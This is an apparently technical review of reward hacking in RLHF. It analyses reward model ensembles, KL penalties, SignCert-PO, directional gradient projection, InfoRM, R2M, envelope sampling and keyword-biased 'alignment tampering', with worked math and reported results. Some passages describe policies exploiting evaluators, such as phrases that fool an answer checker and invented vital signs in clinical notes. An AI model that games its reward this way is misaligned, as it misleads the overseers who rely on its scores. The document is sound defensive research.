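*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several expert subnetworks inside one reward model and then merges them. In a test with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, versions trained with more experts generally kept higher gold scores than using the mean, minimum or penalized mean of an ensemble's scores, or averaging the models' weights. The merged models' gold scores still declined after peaking.

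Averaging reward models works best when their biases point in opposite directions. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that one reward model favored bright, complex, vividly colored pictures and another favored the opposite. Their ensemble's bias fell in between.

### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why some errors survive averaging. For a fixed prompt, write member $j$'s score for a response as

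$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

Here $q$ is the true reward, $b_j$ is a constant offset for the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero over them. The scores must first be on a common scale. With bars for averages over members, the combined score and each member's distance from it are

$$R = q + \bar b + \bar e, \qquad r_j - R = (b_j - \bar b) + (e_j - \bar e)$$

If $e_j$ is the error of member $j$, the ensemble's mean score is off by the average error $\bar e$, which a policy can exploit. Disagreement between members doesn't reveal $\bar e$, because it cancels when their scores are subtracted. Disagreement comes only from the remainders $e_j - \bar e$, which sum to zero over the members and so can't affect the mean. If the members' errors form a vector, $\bar e$ determines its component along $(1,\dots,1)$, and disagreement measures only the part perpendicular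 to that direction.

To see how much error remains, suppose that $e_j = s + u_j$, where $s$ is common to all members and the $u_j$ are independent of $s$ and of one another. If every $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then $s$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_j$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging leaves $s$ unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by $J$:

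$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The disagreement $D$ is the variance of the scores across members, and its formula assumes that they have the same offset. For four members and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
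|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

Among ensembles of reward models, the one whose members disagree most has the most reliable mean score. An ensemble whose members nearly agree is hardly better than a single reward model, so low disagreement about a response is poor evidence that its score is right.

More careful analysis of the scores can't solve this problem. Let $h$ be any function of the response that averages zero, and define $q' = q + h$ and $e_j' = e_j - h$. Then

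$$q' + b_j + e_j' = q + b_j + e_j = r_j$$

so both versions of the true reward produce exactly the same scores. For example, suppose that every member scores only clarity, $c$. Readers may care only about clarity, so that the ensemble is perfect, or their true reward may be $c + 3a$, so that every member has an error of $-3a$. The scores are the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

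### Effective size and search

The last column of the table shows how many members with independent errors would give an equally reliable mean:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

As $J$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most two independent members.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine language models used as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

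*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) works out how correlation between members affects an ensemble's accuracy when it chooses between two answers. If each member's evidence for the correct answer is normally distributed with a mean and variance of 1, one member is right 84% of the time. An ensemble of four is right 98% of the time if its members are independent, but only 90% if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more members can't raise accuracy above 92%.

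Optimization makes the remaining error more harmful because it looks for responses with unusually high scores. Afrin and Shihab analyze best-of-N, assuming that the tails of $\bar e$ are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $t > 0$, the largest error among $N$ responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \bar e_i\big] \le \frac1t\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e_i}\big] \le \frac{\log N}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

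The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log N/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log N}$. Apart from the constant offset, the selected response is overrated by at most this amount on average. Its true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount.

For best-of-32, the bound on the error is 2.63 with one member and 2.08 with four members whose correlation is 0.5. The four-member bound reaches 2.63 at $N = 32^{1.6} = 256$, so sampling eight times as many candidates cancels the benefit of the extra members. Even with unlimited members at the same correlation, an increase to 1,024 candidates would cancel the benefit.

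These are upper limits. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest of 32 errors averages about 2.07 for a single ensemble member and 1.64 for an ensemble of four. In 120 simulated settings, Afrin and Shihab found that the actual loss of true reward never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds can fail during policy training, because the policy may learn to produce responses on which the ensemble makes larger errors.

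### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested all 31 combinations of five real reward models on grade-school math problems with checkable answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and about 3% of them were correct. On 120 test problems, the five-member ensemble chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overrated its chosen solutions less.

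The plain mean of all five chose a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 37%. The other rules, including the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the covariance of the errors, did not differ reliably from the mean. Their results ranged from 0.8 points below the mean to 0.8 points above it, a difference of one problem either way, so the test could have missed modest differences. The best single reward model, which the team picked on separate data, did 2.5 points worse than the mean, which is also within sampling error.

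In an earlier test, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, close to the 1.6 in the table.

### When the members share a blind direction

In the earlier example, the true weights are 1 for clarity and 3 for accuracy, and the reward models learn from preference pairs that hardly differ in accuracy. Whether an ensemble reveals the problem depends on how its members learned their weights. The table shows what happens when an answer loses one unit of accuracy, which lowers the true reward by 3.

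| How three members were trained | Weights on accuracy | Change in mean | Change in minimum | Standard deviation across members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons, no weight decay | 2, 3, 4 | −3 | −4 | 0.82 |
| The same comparisons, no weight decay | 2, 2, 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Separate comparisons, strong weight decay | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.008 |

In the first row, the ensemble works as intended. The members give accuracy different weights because the data hardly constrain that weight, and averaging brings the estimate closer to 3. A disagreement penalty would discourage the policy from moving far along this direction, although it would penalize gains in accuracy as well as losses.

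Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons share the sampling error in those comparisons. A linear reward model has only one best fit to a given set of comparisons, so every member learns the same wrong weight. Neural networks also learn their features, so different seeds can still produce some disagreement, as Coste and colleagues found. Members with different seeds also disagree about any weight that the data leave at its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it.

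In the last row, weight decay has removed accuracy from every member's score, so the members agree. Each has a clarity weight of 0.96, so if clarity rises by 2 and accuracy falls by 1, as in the earlier Gaussian example, all their scores rise by about 1.9. A disagreement penalty would have almost no effect on this harmful change.

One member that detects accuracy can make a large difference. Suppose three members score $c$ and a fourth scores $c + 3a$, so their mean is $c + 0.75a$. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two features and $\beta = 0.5$, optimizing this mean raises clarity by 1.25 and accuracy by 0.5, so the true reward rises by 2.75. Using the minimum of the four scores would prevent the harmful change above, because the fourth member's score for it falls by 1. But the minimum doesn't reward an increase in accuracy alone, because the three blind members' scores stay the same.

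Training on different data is one way to get an ensemble member that detects faults the others miss. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of training comparisons affected which faults their reward models detected. New random seeds can't supply information that the comparisons lack, though different pretraining may help a member represent a feature that the others miss.

### What a growing ensemble converges to

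Suppose each member of an ensemble is an independent draw from the reward models that a training procedure could produce, and let $\bar r$ be the average of all these possible reward models. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of members $n$ increases, the true reward earned by optimizing the ensemble's mean converges to the true reward earned by optimizing $\bar r$. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

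The proof first shows that similar rewards lead to similarly good policies. If $\pi_r$ and $\pi_s$ are the optimal policies for bounded rewards $r$ and $s$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r^*]\big| \le C_\beta\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(r-s)^2\big]}$$

The mean of $n$ independent members is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of $\bar r$, and the inequality then applies to the two policies. The rate is more informative than the bound itself, because the paper's limit on $C_\beta$ can be very large. If no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the limit is $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, which is nearly 5 billion for $M = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

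The limiting policy is the one developers want only if $\bar r$ equals the true reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. For the members with strong weight decay, $\bar r$ is about $0.96c + 0.03a$, so adding members brings the policy closer to the optimum for a reward that gives almost no weight to accuracy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give this as the explanation for the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but did not test ensembles themselves.

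### What outside evidence adds

Measuring the common error requires a separate measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. If the anchor measures $q + \eta$ instead of $q$, subtracting it from the scores adds $-\eta$ to every member's apparent error, which looks like an error they share. For the ensemble with an average-error variance of 0.625, an anchor with independent noise of variance 0.4 would raise the estimate of that variance to 1.025. The figure of 1.5 effective members relied on one held-out reward model as the anchor, so it may be too low.

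Using two anchors with independent errors avoids this. The covariance between the two sets of apparent errors reflects only the real error, because the anchors' noise is unrelated. In simulations, this recovered the 0.625 to within 0.002. Independence is hard to guarantee in practice. If both anchors ignore accuracy in the same way as the ensemble, subtracting either one leaves no apparent error, so the audit finds nothing wrong. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they can't both have been good measures of quality on the open-ended prompts.

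Afrin and Shihab use two anchors to compute a certificate, an upper bound on how much the chosen response is overrated. On the math problems, the anchors were an exact answer check and a held-out reward model. With 80 pairs of solutions, the median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. As a result, the certificate took its largest possible value in every case and ruled nothing out. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a useful certificate would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

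Checking one suspected direction takes much less data. If an ensemble gives two kinds of answer equal scores but readers prefer one kind 95% of the time, 20 comparisons are almost always enough to detect the preference that the ensemble misses.

Even a little outside evidence can make a large difference in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math without an answer key. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

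Averaging the rewards from four evaluators, based on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found wrong solutions that most evaluators accepted. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator was instead shown the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it was shown the answer for 1%.

The logarithm in the reward probably helps explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 0.9 to 0.99 when the evaluator can't see the correct answer, which increases the reward by about 0.1. If an evaluator that can see the answer lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.001, the reward falls by 6.8, about 71 times as much. The phrase therefore lowers the average reward if answers are shown for 10% of problems, but still raises it slightly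 if they are shown for 1%.

Outside labels can also improve how an ensemble combines its members. Wang and colleagues fit the weights to a small set of responses with known quality and allow negative weights. Suppose that one member scores $c$ and another scores $c + a$, which gives accuracy too little weight. Weights of −2 and 3 recover the true reward exactly:

$$-2c + 3(c+a) = c + 3a$$

The mean of the two members gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, and no weighted average with positive weights can raise it above 1. If neither member responds to accuracy, no choice of weights can make the ensemble respond to it. The labels then have to be used to train a new member or correct an existing one.

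## What regularization can and cannot correct

Besides ensembles, a common defense against reward hacking is regularization, which constrains training so that it relies less on the details of the score. It can limit how far the policy moves from its reference, change individual weight updates, or restrict what the reward model represents. Most of these methods reduce the damage from a blind direction, but restoring the missing sensitivity requires added information about what readers want.

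### What a KL penalty does to a blind feature

The KL divergence splits into two parts, a fact that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use in one of their proofs. With $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the distributions of the score under the policy and the reference,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\big)\big]$$

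The last term measures how much the policy has changed the mix of responses that share a score $s$. Changing this mix raises the penalty without raising the reward, so the term is zero at the optimum. So if the score measures only clarity, the penalty protects accuracy from sampling noise and the side effects of shared weights, but accuracy can still fall because clearer answers become more common.

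A stronger penalty reduces this fall in true reward but doesn't reverse it. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of −0.5, a budget of $K$ nats lowers the true reward by $0.5\sqrt{2K}$, so only a budget of zero avoids the loss. With a correlation of +0.5, the same budget would raise the true reward by $2.5\sqrt{2K}$, and a strong penalty would only make the gain smaller.

### Heavy-tailed errors

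Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can also fail in a more extreme way. A quantity $X$ has a heavy tail if $e^{tx}P(X>x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t>0$. This means that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, then some policy reaches any given mean proxy reward while staying within any given positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, however small.

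The proof works by making very high scores slightly more common. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the average proxy reward and raises the KL divergence by only 0.02 nats. If the chance is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change adds about 10 to the average and raises the KL divergence by about 10 nats.

If the true reward has a light tail, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. A policy can then have an enormous proxy reward and be no better than the reference. This result assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. It proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both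 keep growing.

They also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If the error $e = r - r^*$ is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence matters because the optimal policy's weighting factor splits in two:

$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{r^*/\beta}\; e^{(r-r^*)/\beta}$$

The factor for the error then has no effect on the distribution of the true reward. (The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ also has to be finite for every $\beta$, which holds for normal tails but not for exponential ones.)

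A blind direction violates the assumption that the reward model's error is independent of the true reward. If the model scores $c$ when the true reward is $c+3a$, its error is $-3a$, which is the $3a$ term of the true reward with its sign reversed. In the Gaussian example, optimization can lower the true reward even though every quantity has a light tail.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can prevent unlimited improvement. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues' paper, the true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches a limit of 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but selection still favors true rewards near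 the top of the range from −1 to 1. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found little sign of heavy tails in their scores. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token strings found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny share of possible strings, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

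Capping the reward eliminates heavy tails but can create a new blind direction. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If its reward has upper and lower limits, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) regularizes individual updates. A response's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the average for its GRPO group. If the advantage has the wrong sign, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, computes how much the reward head would have to change to reverse the sign.

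Changing the head from $w$ to $w+\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta^\top(\phi_j-\bar\phi)$, where $\bar\phi$ is the group's average hidden state. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each response's advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the response's radius. It sets $\epsilon$ in every batch so that a chosen share of responses have a radius smaller than $\epsilon$. Those responses get negative multipliers, which reverse their updates.

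Since $A_j = w^\top(\phi_j-\bar\phi)$, the radius is also the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\phi_j-\bar\phi$. It is small when a response differs from its group mostly in ways that the head ignores, which makes the method relevant to blind directions. Take a head that scores only clarity, $w=(1,0)$, and set $\epsilon$ to 0.4:

| Difference from the group average | Advantage | Radius | Multiplier |
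|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit clearer | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 unit clearer, 3 units less accurate | 1 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| 1 unit clearer, 3 units more accurate | 1 | 0.32 | −0.26 |

Training lowers the probability of the inaccurate answer, although the reward model favors it. It also lowers the probability of the best answer in the table, because the radius doesn't show which direction of change in accuracy is better. An answer that is more accurate but no clearer has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce it. SignCert-PO can therefore limit drift along a blind direction if the hidden state represents the feature, but it doesn't reward improvement.

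The radius also does not distinguish a large difference in harmless wording from a large difference in accuracy. Ono and colleagues describe a Bayesian variant that gives more weight to directions that the preference pairs cover poorly. This variant requires the reward model's training data, which SignCert-PO does not need.

The team tested the method with a larger model as the true reward. The table gives each policy's win rate against human-written reference responses. The last column shows the best result among three other methods: a reward model ensemble, AdvPO, and BSPO, which also changes how the reward model learns.

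| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 (AdvPO) |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 (BSPO) |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 (AdvPO) |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 (AdvPO) |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 (ensemble) |
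| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 (AdvPO) |

On instruction following, ordinary training made both policies worse than at the start, while SignCert-PO improved them. The results for every method are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the settings using the stand-in for the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

With the smallest policy, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's advantage over ordinary training was largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

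### Restricting updates to trusted directions

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits how training can change the policy's weights. The method subtracts a layer's original weight matrix from its current one and applies singular value decomposition, which breaks the difference into a sum of simple changes ordered by size. The largest change gives the leading direction in which training has altered the layer's output.

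In a clean run, the cosine similarity between these directions after 20 training steps and after 80 averaged about 0.8. In a run where the policy learned to exploit a loophole, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

To keep updates on course, Deng and colleagues first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and record the leading directions of change. With these directions as the columns of $U$, they replace each later gradient $G$ with

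$$G' = U\Lambda U^\top G$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to directions with larger singular values. This discards any part of the gradient outside the trusted directions.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured the true reward without it:

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
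|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two methods that smooth the optimization also ended at zero. With one trusted direction, the policy did not fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps, whereas under ordinary training it did so within about 50.

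The study is preliminary and covers one model and one loophole. In that loophole, the reward credits something that shouldn't count, whereas a blind direction is a quality the reward ignores. The projection could still help with a blind direction, because the clean examples contain information that the reward lacks.

In the earlier two-parameter policy, average clarity is $\theta_1$ and average accuracy is $\theta_2-0.5\,\theta_1$. A gradient step for clarity raises only $\theta_1$, so raising clarity by one unit lowers accuracy by half a unit. If fine-tuning on clean examples raises both parameters equally, projecting the same step onto that direction raises each parameter by half a unit, which improves clarity by 0.5 and accuracy by 0.25. If fine-tuning on the clean examples raised only $\theta_1$, the projection would leave the step unchanged.

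### Compressing what the reward model represents

InfoRM, the method of Miao and colleagues, regularizes the reward model itself. It passes each response through an information bottleneck, a short list of numbers $s$ with added random noise, and computes the score $g(s)$ from that list. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \kappa\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

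The penalty would be zero if $s$ were pure noise. Any information $s$ carries about the response increases the penalty, so training keeps that information only if it predicts the preference labels well enough to offset the increase. This is meant to filter out incidental features.

A feature can matter to readers and still predict few labels. In the earlier data set whose answers hardly differed in accuracy, knowing the difference in clarity raises the average log-probability of a label by about 0.09 nats, while knowing the difference in accuracy raises it by at most 0.00045. If encoding a feature takes one nat per pair, training drops accuracy once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.00045 but keeps clarity until $\kappa$ reaches 0.09. Like weight decay, the bottleneck thus puts poorly covered features at risk. If annotators never notice factual errors, accuracy predicts nothing, and any positive $\kappa$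 favors removing it.

Miao and colleagues' benchmark results show no such loss on average. InfoRM was 0.6 to 6.2 points more accurate than a standard reward model for all four base models on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. It also gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench. These averages could still hide a loss on rare features.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained against InfoRM clearly beat those trained against a standard reward model without a KL penalty. When the standard reward model was combined with a KL penalty, the InfoRM policies won more comparisons than they lost on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts with two base models, and lost more than they won with the other two.

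The team therefore added a second regularizer. It subtracts a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

from the reward, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ for responses from the model before reinforcement learning. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking, such as overcautious or repetitive ones, tended to have large distances. With this penalty, InfoRM won more comparisons than it lost on the harmlessness prompts with every base model.

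The distance measures how unusual a response is, so penalizing it can favor the worse answer. Suppose $s$ represents clarity and accuracy, which have a correlation of −0.5 in the earlier responses. An answer with a clarity of 2 and an accuracy of −1 is at a distance of 2.0. If its accuracy were +1, the distance would be 3.1, because answers that are both clear and accurate are rarer. A score that measures only clarity rates the two equally, so after the penalty the less accurate answer has the higher reward.

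### Updating the reward model without new labels

As the policy changes, its responses become less like those a fixed reward model was trained on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model through a small attention layer. It then retrains only that layer and the reward head, treating the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Another loss term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt.

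With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The policy's hidden states evidently contributed useful information, because replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%, and retraining the reward head without the hidden states gave only 31.0%.

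R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores, not from new human judgements, so the labels contain no information about whether an ignored feature should raise or lower the reward. Suppose the reward model scores only clarity, and clarity and accuracy have a correlation of −0.5 among the policy's responses. The response labelled as preferred is then usually the less accurate one. A gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss lowers the weight on accuracy by half as much as it raises the weight on clarity. The weight on accuracy started at zero, so the reward model begins to penalize accuracy. With a correlation of +0.5, the same step would make it begin to reward accuracy. The gains that Huang and colleagues report suggest the original scores were a good enough guide to overall quality, but don't show what happened to qualities those scores missed.

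### Choosing which responses to label

Envelope sampling collects new judgements on responses chosen to reflect what an optimized policy might produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cheap judge and a limited number of expert labels. It uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the original policy against the corrected version.

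Labeling the original policy's typical responses can miss the important errors. If a bad kind of answer makes up 0.1% of its responses but would make up half of the optimized policy's, most small samples won't contain one. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the team draws responses to label, and $\hat r$ the corrected reward. Training on $\hat r$ instead of the true reward loses at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(q)\; \mathrm{Var}_q(r^*-\hat r), \qquad C(q) = \max_{f\in F,\;y}\frac{\pi_f(y)}{q(y)}$$

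of the KL-penalized true reward. Here $F$ is a set of plausible rewards, and $\pi_f$ is the optimal policy for $f$. The coverage factor $C(q)$ is large if some plausible reward would make common a response that the sample is unlikely to include. In the example above, it is at least 500 when the team samples from the original policy.

The envelope is the distribution $q$ that minimizes $C(q)$. The highest probability that any $\pi_f$ gives a response $y$ is $\bar\pi(y)=\max_f\pi_f(y)$. By the definition of $C(q)$, $C(q)\,q(y)\ge\bar\pi(y)$ for every response, and summing over responses gives $C(q)\ge\sum_y\bar\pi(y)$. Choosing $q$ proportional to $\bar\pi$ attains this bound.

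In practice, the team trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps less probable responses more often than common ones. The bound assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within a set distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this. A judge that ignores an important quality could easily be farther from the true reward than the bound allows.

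The test of the method used clinical notes that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote from doctor-patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness, including whether they documented vital signs such as blood pressure. It overrated notes with invented measurements because it responded to the presence of vital signs but largely did not detect whether they were real. A stronger model labeled eight notes in place of physicians, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

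| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Labeling the right notes prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level.

A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The policy was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% afterward. With 256 labels on the policy's typical answers, the error rate after optimization stayed above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it fell to 2.1%. The correction replaced the judge's score with the truth for every labeled answer, so the experiment tests the choice of which answers to label, but not whether a corrected judge generalizes to new answers.

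### When an unwanted feature accompanies quality

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created a case in which several of these defenses fail. They trained a Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the Qwen model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

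An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor the keyword, and PPO raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%. The team repeated the experiment with three reward models designed to resist reward hacking: InfoRM, the weight-averaged model of Ramé and colleagues, and RRM, which augments the data to separate relevant signals from artifacts. All three scored answers higher when they contained the keyword.

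| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

InfoRM and RRM reduced the bias, but they also lost much of the improvement in quality. InfoRM's bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels, and the keyword predicted them well. The bottleneck can therefore keep a common feature that readers don't want and discard a rare one that they do.

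Four reward models not trained on these pairs preferred the version without "AI" when two answers were otherwise similar. Best-of-N selection with these models still made the keyword more common, because the better answers contained it and the mild preference against it wasn't enough to offset this. Correlation can lower accuracy in the same way when the score ignores accuracy.

Hahm and colleagues also ran five rounds of collecting fresh labels on the optimized policy's answers and retraining the reward model. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. The optimized policy used the keyword in nearly every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained it. A reward model can't learn from such pairs whether the keyword itself is good or bad.

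The team deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and whether ordinary training produces such strong links is an open question. But even when only 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary data set had the keyword only in the preferred answer, best-of-N selection amplified the keyword about as much as it did with the original biased data.

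## Why correcting one feature can move pressure to another

A developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers can subtract points for length, then check that the scores no longer depend on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that a correction can pass this check even though the policy trained on the corrected scores gets worse. The features of a policy's responses are correlated, so removing the reward for one also changes the others. In reward bias substitution, the correction shifts the policy toward another unwanted feature, and the true reward stagnates or falls.

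### Subtracting a feature from the score

To measure how much a score depends on each feature, the paper fits the score as a weighted sum of the features. With $z$ for the list of feature values, the weights are

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}\big[zz^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}\big[z\,r\big]$$

The averages are over the audit distribution, the responses on which the developer tests the reward model. The paper calls $g$ the linear reliance of the score on the features. The standard correction for feature $i$ subtracts its contribution:

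$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,z_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, reliance on feature $i$ is then exactly zero, and reliance on every other feature is unchanged. Null-space projection, which removes a direction from the hidden state, is a similar correction.

The result is guaranteed only for the responses used to estimate $g$. Suppose length $\ell$ contributes $\ell + \ell^2$ to the score, and lengths in the audit are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reliance on length in the audit is 1, so the correction subtracts $\ell$ and leaves $\ell^2$, which has no linear relation to length there. But if the policy's answers are one unit longer on average, $\ell^2$ mostly rises with length, and the correction only reduces the reliance on length among those answers from 3 to 2.

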